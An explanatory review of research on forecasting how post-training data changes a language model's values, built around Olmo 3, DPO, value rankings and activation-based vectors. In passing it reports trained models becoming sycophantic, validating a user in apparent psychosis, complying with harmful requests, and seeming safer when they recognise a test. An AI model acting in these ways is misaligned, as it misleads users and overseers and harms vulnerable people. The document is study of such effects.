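# Predicting how post-training data will change a language model's values

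## The prediction problem and the ideas it rests on

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. This produces a base model that writes fluently but has no settled way of answering a user. Developers then post-train the base model on a much smaller collection of example conversations to turn it into an assistant. The assistant acquires most of its character at this stage, including how readily it refuses requests, how much it jokes, and how far it defers to the user. Researchers who study value change investigate whether they can predict which of these traits will strengthen and which will weaken, using the post-training data and the model as it was before post-training.

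Olmo 3, a family of models whose weights, training data and intermediate versions are all public, provides a case that shows why developers would want to predict how post-training data will change a model's values. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter assistant pairs each of 259,922 prompts with a better and a worse response. About 26,700 of the prompts come from three collections of safety prompts. The developers prepared the data carefully by the standards of open models. They filtered the prompts by topic, removed overlaps with their test sets, limited the difference in length between the two responses in the chat portion, and tried nine hand-made mixtures before settling on one.

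Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, ranked the values the model showed at each stage of its training. The stage before the preference data had made the model more cautious, and the preference data made it less cautious again. Values they class as safe, including age-appropriateness and responsiveness to trauma, fell in the ranking relative to values such as luxury and sexual freedom. The developers' own safety score for the 7B model did not reflect this shift, since it was 89.5 before the preference stage and 89.9 after it, but the 32B model's score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, trained a different base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the Olmo data and also found a lower safety score after the preference stage. In one example, the earlier version refuses an unsafe request and the later version complies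 but adds disclaimers. The cause therefore seems to be the data rather than something specific to Olmo.

### The task

Write M for the starting model, D for the dataset, and v(M) for a list of scores, one for each value. Training M on D produces a new model M′. The task is to estimate

$$\Delta v = v(M') - v(M)$$

from M and D alone. The forecaster may run M on the data and look at its internal computations, but may not train it. Sun, Conmy and Engels score a forecast by the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes, a number from -1 to 1 that says how well two rankings agree. A forecast can thus do well by putting the values in the right order, even if it has the size of every change wrong.

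*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) sets a related task, in which the training data all exemplify one value and the forecaster must predict how far the trained model will follow each of the other values. The answer is often counterintuitive. For example, the paper cites work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

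### Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization

Two kinds of post-training matter here. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example responses. Each example pairs a prompt x with a response y, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower −log π_θ(y | x), where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. This makes the example responses more likely, and usually similar responses too.

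Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older and more laborious procedure, in which developers first fit a reward model r to human preferences and then use reinforcement learning to maximize the reward, with a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference model π_ref. The best possible model under that objective has a known form:

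$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

Solving for r gives the reward as β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley-Terry model of preference, on which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. In that difference the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model. Let g(y) = log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) stand for the gain of a response y: how much likelier it has become than it was under the reference model, which is normally the starting model itself. The loss is then

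$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\operatorname{mean}_{D}\;\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The mean runs over all pairs in the dataset. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more than the rejected one, so each training step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both gains are zero and every pair has the same weight of one half. The first update is therefore an average, over the dataset, of the push toward the chosen response minus the push toward the rejected one.

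With this loss, the chosen response only has to differ from the rejected one in the direction the developers want, and need not be good in itself. The Olmo developers relied on this for about half of their preference data, taking the chosen response from a strong model (Qwen3-32B) and the rejected response from a weak one (Qwen3-0.6B), on the theory that the model learns from the difference in quality. For their reasoning model, further SFT on the strong model's responses lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the strong-against-weak pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

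The gap can also teach a model other behaviours. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer once the user objects. After DPO on strong-against-weak pairs, Olmo-3-7B did so 35% of the time. When the labels on the same responses were swapped, the rate was 0.6%. Both runs used the same texts, so any forecast of DPO's effect must represent the contrast within each pair. The labels also recorded which model wrote each response without judging its caution, which may partly explain why so many safety prompts did not protect Olmo.

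### Expressed values

Sun, Conmy and Engels borrow a definition of values as "normative considerations that influence an AI response to a subjective inquiry". Suppose a user asks how to tell a friend that his business plan is weak, a question with no single right answer. The model gives weight to candour if it goes straight to the flaws, or to kindness if it begins with encouragement. In this sense the model expresses a value, even though nobody mentioned values.

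Asking the model whether it values candour is a different measurement. A model can endorse candour in the abstract and still flatter a user who shows it a business plan, and for most purposes the flattery matters more. Liu and colleagues follow the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who saw values as standards that guide action and become most apparent when challenged. So they test models on scenarios with two possible actions, each supported by a different, competing value.

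A single reply is also not enough to identify a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) distinguishes a stance, the explicit position that a response takes on one prompt, from a value, the latent position behind a model's responses to many prompts on a topic. For example, an answer in favour of stopping all immigration is a stance. Estimating the value requires looking at the probabilities of different stances across the topic. Under any of these definitions, a value is a regularity in what the model writes, and using the word does not imply that the model cares about anything.

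### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. Each layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result to that list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

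A list of n numbers is also a point in a space of n dimensions, and the step from one point to another has a direction. Much recent work rests on the idea that a trait can correspond to such a direction. Researchers usually look for it by collecting responses that show the trait and responses that do not, averaging the activations of each group, and subtracting the second average from the first. If the idea is right, activations should lie further along the resulting vector when a text shows the trait, and adding the vector to the residual stream should make the model's output show the trait more. Bhalla and colleagues built such vectors for five traits, including formality, cheerfulness and overconfidence, and used them to detect the traits and to steer the model. Blank and colleagues cite several studies that found a direction for sycophancy that has a causal effect on behaviour and is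 separate from the direction for truthfulness.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) offers some evidence that fine-tuning itself moves a model along such directions. For each belief that training had instilled, the experimenters took the average difference in activation between the trained and the untrained model, then added that difference to the untrained model at a single layer. This shifted the untrained model's answers by at most 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points in the three models tested, so one vector can reproduce some of the effect of training. But computing that vector requires the trained model, which a forecaster does not have.

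A forecast needs the stronger assumption that the starting model already represents the training examples in a way that shapes what it will learn from them. *Represented but misread* (2026) bears on this, though it studies judgements of authorship, not values. The experimenters trained models on a small number of labelled texts and then tested them on another genre. The models' answers followed a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) fitted in the base model more closely than they followed classifiers that see only the surface of the text. What the models learned from the examples seems to have depended on how the base model already represented them.

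Methods for predicting value change combine these ideas. They represent each training example as the direction in which it seems to push the model, and each value as another direction. The dot product of the two measures how far the example pushes the model toward the value. Averaging this over the dataset gives one number per value, which can be compared with the numbers for other values.

### Why predict, when one can trace causes afterwards?

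Training data attribution, an older line of research, works backwards from a behaviour that a trained model already shows to the training examples that influenced it most. Developers can then delete those examples and retrain the model, which sometimes works well. Removing the 30,000 preference pairs that scored highest under one such method, by Xiao and Aranguri, cut an unwanted behaviour by 63%.

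Sun, Conmy and Engels applied the same method to Olmo-3-7B, which after DPO had learned to validate the beliefs of a user who appeared to be in psychosis. The training pair with the highest score favoured complying over refusing, but a pair at the bottom of the ranking favoured refusing. The scores don't explain why the first kind of pair prevailed. Any ranking has a top and a bottom, so if the model had learned to refuse instead, attribution would have produced an equally convincing example for that.

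The sycophancy results show the same difficulty at the scale of a whole dataset. DPO raised Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement from 12% to 32%. Blank and colleagues searched the preference data for overt sycophancy and found none. They then used Xiao and Aranguri's method to score the pairs and removed up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring ones, but the model's sycophancy did not fall. The signal was spread thinly across the data rather than concentrated in a small set of examples. The outcome was still largely predictable from the models that wrote the responses. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of these models, the log ratio of the two writers' own sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. That forecast used no activations and covered a single behaviour in fairly small models, but it shows that a property of the whole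 dataset can predict a change that isn't visible in individual examples.

For reasons like these, Sun, Conmy and Engels argue that prediction is the better test of understanding. Predicting what a dataset will teach requires some grasp of how its conflicting examples add up, while explaining the result afterwards does not. The argument is sound within limits, because a forecast can also succeed for shallow reasons. If most values rise and fall with a model's general readiness to refuse, a forecaster who guesses the change in refusal correctly can put most of the several hundred values in the right order while understanding only that one change. A failed forecast is therefore more informative than a successful one, unless the test rules out such shortcuts. The two approaches also overlap, since Sun, Conmy and Engels note that any attribution method implies a method of prediction, provided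 that the traits in question generalize. They differ mainly in whether the trained model is available when the scoring begins.

Prediction is useful in practice because experiments require so many training runs. To measure how single values affect one another, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each of four base models separately on 66 values by SFT and 49 by DPO, a total of 460 runs, and then tested the results on thousands of scenarios. Real alignment targets combine many values, and 66 values already form 2,145 pairs, so nobody will train a model for every combination. A forecast from activations only requires running the starting model on the data, without training or evaluating a new model.

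When developers discover an unwanted trait in a finished model, they usually train it away with more data, which may have unexpected effects of its own. Bhalla and colleagues want them to inspect a preference dataset before training, while they can still remove examples, correct the reward or otherwise keep the model from learning a trait that nobody meant to reward. In Olmo's case, a forecast that put the cautious values near the bottom of the list would have given the developers a reason to investigate further, even though the safety score had barely changed. However, they would have had to trust the forecast more than their own benchmark, which is a lot of trust to place in a method whose authors call their results "somewhat inconclusive".

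## Measuring a model's values before and after training

To test a forecast of value change, researchers have to measure the model's values before and after training. Sun, Conmy and Engels use an evaluation from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), in which Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents that set out how AI companies want their models to behave. Zhang's team collected requests that force a model to favour one value at the expense of another, expecting models to diverge wherever a specification gives no clear guidance.

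### From a query to a position

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) lists 3,307 values that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, showed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from this list and had language models write a user query for each pair in which the two values conflict. One query, for task adherence and business optimization, asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote variants of each query in which the user already leans towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 usable queries.

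Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the queries. Zhang and colleagues kept those with widely differing answers and removed some that were similar to each other. Sun, Conmy and Engels use the remaining 43,960 queries.

Scoring an answer takes two steps, because models asked for a number directly tend to give inconsistent ones. Claude 4 Opus first writes a rubric for the query. For each of the two values, it describes seven ways of answering, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A judge model then reads the answer and decides which description it matches for each value, which gives the answer two scores.

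*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who claims to be helping the police with a cold case and asks how investigators recover files from a suspect's wiped hard drive. The query tests "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and referred the user to the cybercrime unit. The judge scored this answer 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so legal justice wins, even though the answer does little to serve either value.

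Many of the 3,307 labels mean nearly the same thing, so Sun, Conmy and Engels use Huang and colleagues' coarser grouping into 265 values. This also gives more data on each value. With two values per query, the average number of queries per value rises from about 27 to about 330.

### From match-ups to scores

Sun, Conmy and Engels treat each query as a contest that the value with the higher position wins. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model, the same model of comparisons that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. It assigns each value i a score s_i such that

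$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two values with equal scores each win half of the contests between them, and a value whose score is 1 higher wins about 73% of the time. The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed results most probable. Hua and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the original labels, with an added term for queries whose wording favours one side.

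Suppose there are only three values. Before training, the language model chooses candour over kindness in 60 of 100 queries, and kindness over playfulness in 75 of 100. No query compares candour with playfulness. Candour's score is then ln(60/40) = 0.41 higher than kindness's, and kindness's score is ln(75/25) = 1.10 higher than playfulness's. Candour therefore scores ln(1.5 × 3) = 1.50 higher than playfulness, which implies that the language model would choose candour over playfulness about 82% of the time. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary, and here the three scores are set to average zero.

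Now suppose that training reverses the first result, so that candour wins only 40 of its 100 queries against kindness, while everything else stays the same. The value change Δv is the difference between the scores after and before training:

| Value | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | 0.64 | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Kindness | 0.23 | 0.50 | +0.27 |
| Playfulness | −0.87 | −0.60 | +0.27 |

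Bradley-Terry scores are relative, so a value's score can rise just because other values lost. Playfulness, for example, rises as much as kindness does, although it wins exactly as often as before. If training made a model express every value more strongly by the same amount, every contest would have the same winner and no score would change. When Sun, Conmy and Engels report that safe values fell in Olmo, they mean that these values lost contests they used to win.

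The spread of a model's scores also depends on how consistently it chooses. Hua and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-4 both put "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint", but the lead was 1.73 in GPT-4.1-mini, which corresponds to winning about 85% of contests, and 7.10 in Grok-4, which corresponds to more than 99.9%. Training that made a model more consistent without changing its priorities would therefore raise the scores at the top of its ranking and lower those at the bottom.

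A single list of scores describes some models much better than others. Hua and colleagues fitted the scores to 90% of the queries and used them to predict the winners in the rest. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a value has the same strength in every context, and that if value A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A will tend to beat C. Either assumption may not hold for a language model. For example, a model might put candour first when it reviews a business plan and kindness first when it helps with a eulogy, and one score for each value can't represent that.

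Hua and colleagues also tested the rankings outside the original queries. An automated auditor held longer conversations with four models about 20 pairs of values, and the models favoured the higher-ranked value more often than chance. The rankings were much less useful for predicting refusals, since rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values generally did not make it more willing to comply. These tests were small, but they suggest that a high score for a value is weak evidence of what a model will do when its refusal rules apply.

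### How Olmo's values moved

Sun, Conmy and Engels ran the evaluation on Olmo-3-7B at five points: after pre-training, after SFT on reasoning examples (Think SFT), after SFT on ordinary assistant responses (Instruct SFT), after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The ranking changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during Think SFT, and least during reinforcement learning.

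Safe values ranked low in the base model, as expected of a model that continues any text it receives, including harmful requests. Both SFT stages moved the model towards safety, and DPO then moved it back. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* attributes the shift towards safety to the safety examples in the SFT data. Much of the change during DPO may be a lower readiness to refuse, as Sun, Conmy and Engels concluded in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short workshop paper. They later built a revised evaluation to reduce the influence of refusals.

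They suspect that reinforcement learning changed so little because it rewarded Olmo only on tasks with checkable answers and used no further preference data. That is plausible, but this stage also came last, after SFT and DPO had already shaped the model. A single training pipeline can't show whether the rewards or the order explains the small change.

### What supervised fine-tuning sets and preference data leaves alone

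*Value Drifts* uses a different measure to track a model's values during training. It takes 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. At regular intervals during training, the model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral towards the topic. Averaging these probabilities gives three numbers per topic. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, the numbers for one topic can change without affecting those for any other.

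The experimenters trained four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two common SFT datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and responses. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca left the probability of a neutral answer almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

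Among the training examples that touched on the 11 topics, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Counting these stances would have given a fair forecast of which way each model would move, without examining its activations.

The experimenters next trained the resulting models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO and two alternatives, PPO and SimPO. PPO follows the older procedure from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, which uses a separate reward model. SimPO resembles DPO but drops the reference model and requires only that the chosen response lead the rejected one by a fixed margin. *Value Drifts* describes the changes as minimal. That is fair for DPO on UltraFeedback, since no probability moved by more than 0.13 on the three topics in the paper's table. But on climate change, PPO raised support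 by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, which is more than Alpaca had shifted views on immigration.

The paper's explanation is that these datasets have a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses take similar stances and differ mostly in length, tone and style. To test this, the experimenters had a large model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one in favour of a given value and one against it. They then labelled either the supporting or the opposing responses as chosen. When they chose the supporting responses, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 0.53, while SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO left it unchanged. Preference data with a wide value gap can therefore change a model's values, but the size of the change depends on the algorithm.

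DPO with the labels reversed moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration. A forecast that represents each pair by the difference between its two responses cannot capture this result, because swapping the labels only reverses the sign of that difference. The predicted effect would be equal and opposite, but the actual effect depended on which stance the model already favoured.

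DPO changed Olmo's values a good deal, which may be consistent with these results despite the apparent conflict. Olmo's preference data includes many safety prompts, and many of the 265 values concern whether a model complies with a request. A model could become more willing to comply with risky requests without changing its stance on immigration.

### Mixing opinions in known proportions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues control the content of the data more tightly. They started with multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, chose pairs of groups that differ in political party, education or religion, and kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers differ. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They wrote 25 paraphrases of some of the questions for training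 and held out the rest to see whether a learned preference would spread to them.

In each training set, a proportion p of the answers came from the first group and the rest from the second, for p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The experimenters trained three base models with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so that most models had no strong preference when the last stage began.

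The agreement score is the number of the model's answers that match the first group's majority, divided by the number that match either group's. A score of 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups. If the first group supplies 70% of the answers in the training data and the trained model scores above 0.7, training has amplified the imbalance. All five training paths amplified it on questions whose paraphrases appeared in training. Scores on the held-out questions also followed the training mixture, but less closely, and levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. Amplification was strongest after SFT and on paths that ended in DPO, and weakest on paths that ended in GRPO. It shrank when the model reasoned before answering.

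Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested whether further training can undo a preference. They further trained eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, on different mixtures. A second round of SFT on a mixture between 40% and 60% brought every version to equal agreement with both parties. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement. On some training paths that included GRPO, no mixture restored equal agreement, probably because a strongly partisan model gives nearly the same answer in every sample, so the rewards hardly differ and GRPO has little to learn from.

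These results largely agree with *Value Drifts*. In both studies, SFT readily reshapes a model's values, while DPO preserves more of the existing ones. DPO can still move values a long way when the data contains a clear contrast and the starting model is not resistant to the change. The survey questions provide such a contrast by design. In the newer study, reinforcement learning changed opinions when the rewards concerned opinions, which supports the view that Olmo's values stayed put because its rewards concerned something else. But GRPO's difficulty with strongly partisan models suggests that earlier training matters too.

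Models with the same score can differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers, which affects what a forecast can capture. The experimenters told models that were close to neutral to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other group's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had been neutral throughout switched 58% of the relevant answers, while those that had started Republican or Democratic and then become neutral switched only 7% and 5%, respectively.

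The other finding is that training data can pass on a preference without containing any visible opinions. The experimenters had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including one of school mathematics, and then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models took on some of their teacher's preference. Counting stances would have worked well for WildChat and Alpaca, but these answers contained no visible stances to count.

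### What a judge's scores leave uncertain

Liu, Xu and colleagues avoid model judges by scoring multiple-choice answers, but people seldom ask an assistant multiple-choice questions. The 265-value evaluation is closer to ordinary use, but models wrote its queries and rubrics and also assign the positions. What a value means in the evaluation therefore depends partly on how its rubric defines it. In the wiped hard drive case, one reader might think that withholding help from an investigation harms legal justice, while another might think that leaving the evidence to the police protects it. Hua and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell what such labels measure without reading the queries behind them.

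Other judges might well disagree. Zhang and colleagues asked three leading models whether responses complied with OpenAI's specification, and each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. Matching a response to a rubric is a different task from judging compliance, so agreement on value positions could be higher or lower. *Value Drifts* reports a more direct check, in which two of its researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%. However, choosing among three stances, as they did, is easier than placing an answer on a seven-point scale.

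Comparing a model with its earlier version removes some of this error. If a judge always overrates kindness, it will do so both before and after training, and most of the bias will cancel. The bias won't cancel if training changes the feature that misleads the judge. For example, training on preference data often makes a model's answers longer or warmer in tone. If the judge scores warmth as kindness, its scores will then suggest that the model's values changed when only its style did.

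Zhang and colleagues kept these 43,960 queries because twelve models seemed to disagree on them, which makes the evaluation sensitive to differences but unrepresentative of everyday requests. They also used the same kind of judge to measure this disagreement, so they probably kept some queries because the judge had rated an answer incorrectly.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, cite evidence that models which remark that they are being evaluated appear safer than they otherwise would. Such remarks were about twice as frequent in Olmo-3.1-32B-Think as in Olmo-3-32B-Think, although the only difference is that Olmo-3.1-32B-Think had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Both models are larger than Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and reason at length, so the smaller model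 may not share this tendency. If a model does become better at recognizing tests during training, that could explain part of a measured rise in safe values. Someone forecasting from the content of the training data would have no reason to expect that part of the rise.

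## Turning training examples and values into vectors

To predict the changes that the evaluation measures, a forecaster needs one number for each value. Sun, Conmy and Engels compute these numbers with an algorithm that they assembled from earlier work. They represent each training example d by a datapoint vector u_d, the direction in which it seems to push the model, and each value i by a value vector w_i of length one. The dot product u_d · w_i is the example's projection on the value, and the mean projection over all N examples is the value's predicted score:

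$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} u_d \cdot w_i$$

The forecast is the ranking of the values by p_i. Most of the difficulty is in building the vectors, since researchers have several methods for each kind.

### Datapoint vectors from activations

The simplest datapoint vectors are differences between mean activations. To get a mean activation, a researcher feeds the starting model a prompt x followed by a response y, records the activation at a given layer for each token of the response, and averages over the T response tokens:

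$$\bar a(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t(x,y)$$

The model processes the response y but doesn't generate it, so y can come from any source. The average includes only response tokens, but the prompt still affects it because each response token's activation depends on all the text before it.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, represent a preference pair by the difference between the mean activations on its chosen response y_w and its rejected response y_l:

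$$u_d = \bar a(x,y_w) - \bar a(x,y_l)$$

DPO should push the model towards the activations associated with the chosen response and away from those associated with the rejected one, which is a reason to subtract the rejected response's activations from the chosen response's. The subtraction also removes much of what the two responses share, such as topic and language.

An SFT example has only one response, so the data contains nothing to subtract. Sun, Conmy and Engels subtract the natural response ŷ, which is the starting model's own answer to the prompt:

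$$u_d = \bar a(x,y) - \bar a(x,\hat y)$$

This formula comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a widely used way of finding directions for character traits. Goodfire, where Aranguri works, says the DPO version extends that work to preference training and arbitrary behaviours.

Suppose a training example answers a question about tax returns with a joke. If the starting model would have answered seriously, the difference between the two answers should point towards playfulness. The difference is zero if the model would have told the same joke, no matter how funny it is.

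There is a mathematical reason for comparing with the natural response. When a model samples its own responses, the expected gradient of their log-probability is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x)\big] = \sum_{\hat y} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

This holds because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to one. Subtracting this average therefore doesn't change the SFT gradient, so one can also describe an SFT step as a push towards the dataset's response and away from the model's typical response. The natural response then has the same role in SFT as the rejected response in DPO. However, the identity applies to parameter gradients, not activations, and a single sampled response is a noisy substitute for the average. The identity makes subtracting activations reasonable but doesn't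 prove that it works.

Sun, Conmy and Engels warn that neither difference captures everything that matters. A base model may answer a prompt by rambling or writing more questions, which makes its natural response a poor point of comparison. The natural response is also a poor comparison if SFT is strong enough to make the model forget much of its earlier behaviour.

The DPO formula has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the natural response. On a ten-point safety scale, the rejected response might score 1, the chosen response 3 and the starting model's natural response 8. The difference between chosen and rejected would point towards safety, even though both responses are much less safe than what the model already writes. Sun, Conmy and Engels encountered this problem with the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF, where the difference pointed towards safety but the trained model became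 less safe.

A forecaster has to read all the responses with the starting model, since the trained model does not exist yet. Evidence from Xiao and Aranguri suggests that this is no handicap. They studied a behaviour that OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO: it sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. They built a vector for this behaviour by subtracting the mean activation on harmless answers from the mean activation on harmful ones. When the starting model read both kinds of answer, adding the vector to its activations raised its rate of harmful answers from about zero to 29%. When the trained model read the harmful answers instead, the vector raised the rate to only 19%. The two versions pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.89 and 0.96 depending on the layer. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors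 after scaling both to length one, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

### Averaging over tokens and choosing layers

Averaging over tokens gives short and long responses equal weight, but it discards each token's position. If a response opens with a ten-token warning and then complies for 490 tokens, the warning's tokens make up only 2% of the average, although a reader might consider the warning the most important part. The first few words of a response often determine whether the model refuses, so the average may give too little weight to the tokens where two responses differ.

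The researcher must also decide which layer to take activations from. Xiao and Aranguri tried adding their vector at each layer from 16 to 26 of OLMo 2 7B, found that it changed behaviour most at layers 19 and 20, and used layer 20. Liu and colleagues tested every layer and kept the one where a vector steered the model most strongly on held-out questions. Steering is a sensible criterion because a vector can separate two sets of texts well at a layer where adding it barely affects what the model writes.

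Sun, Conmy and Engels avoid the choice by joining the vectors from different layers end to end. The dot product of two such vectors is just the sum of the dot products at each layer:

$$u_d \cdot w_i = \sum_{\ell} u_{d,\ell} \cdot w_{i,\ell}$$

All the layers therefore contribute to the forecast, but the later ones usually dominate unless the researcher rescales them. This is because activations in the residual stream tend to grow as each layer adds to the running sum. Xiao and Aranguri also join all the layers when they search for behaviours they have not specified in advance, since they then have no target behaviour to test the steering with.

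### Gradients and text embeddings

Differences between activations compare what the model represents when it reads two responses. They do not involve the training loss at all. A second method uses the loss directly and takes the negative gradient with respect to the activations:

$$u_d = -\nabla_{a} L(d)$$

Here L(d) is the SFT or DPO loss on example d. The negative gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would lower the loss fastest. Sun, Conmy and Engels use it to approximate the update that the example encourages. The same formula works for SFT and DPO, and it doesn't require a natural response.

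The two methods can disagree about the same example. A gradient depends on how much the model still has to learn from a response, so it is close to zero when the model already predicts every token of an SFT response with near certainty. That response may still differ a good deal from the one sampled as the model's natural response. A gradient also reflects whatever would make the next token more likely, which may be a particular word or punctuation mark rather than a trait. Averaging over many examples should remove some of this detail, but only if it varies between examples.

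The third method ignores the starting model's internal computations. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a single vector and gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors. Sun, Conmy and Engels use one from OpenAI to represent both the training examples and the values, taking differences between embeddings where the activation method takes differences between activations. For a preference pair, with e(y) as the embedding of response y, the datapoint vector is

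$$u_d = e(y_w) - e(y_l)$$

The embedding baseline helps show whether a successful forecast depends on the starting model's own representation of the text. If embeddings predict the changes as well as activations do, the meaning of the text is enough for the forecast, and there is no evidence that the starting model's representation adds anything. Embeddings should do worse when a model learns something that the text does not state. For example, an embedding model represents buggy code as ordinary programming, whereas the starting model might also represent it as careless.

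Liu and colleagues test embedding a value either from a written description or by embedding responses that support and oppose it and averaging the differences. Comparing the two separates the benefit of having examples of behaviour from that of looking inside the model.

### Value vectors

The value vector is the usual difference of means, from responses that support the value and responses that oppose it, divided by its own length:

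$$w_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}}{\lVert \bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-} \rVert}$$

Without the division, a value whose two groups of responses happened to differ more would receive larger projections from every dataset.

Sun, Conmy and Engels build each value's vector from the example responses in the evaluation's own rubrics, so the forecast and the measurement use the same definition of the value. This helps when a label such as "legal justice" could mean several things, but any quirk of the rubrics then affects both. For instance, if the rubrics always illustrate a value with a refusal, its vector will point partly towards refusing.

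To avoid this overlap, Liu and colleagues have the base model generate prompts with supporting and opposing responses for each value, without using anything from the later training or test data. They can therefore test whether prediction works without advance knowledge of the evaluation, but each vector depends on how well the base model can act out the value.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapts the persona-vector method to base models. In the original method, as the paper describes it, researchers instruct an assistant to show a trait in one set of answers and suppress it in another. A judge model then removes answers that fail to do so or make no sense. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii's team described a character called Alex, who either has or lacks the trait, and had the model continue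 a text about what Alex would do in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. For each trait, they combined 20 prompts with five phrasings, which gave 100 continuations to filter.

The team also tested how much the framing matters for a vector representing evil. They extracted the vector from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues or from stories, and tested each version on all three kinds of text. The version from descriptions raised the judge's rating of evil by 11.2 points out of 100 on descriptions, 21.5 on dialogues and 6.7 on stories. Without steering, the average ratings were below 2. The effect was statistically significant in every combination except the dialogue version on stories. The method therefore finds a direction that generalizes to some extent, but the size of its effect depends a good deal on the setting.

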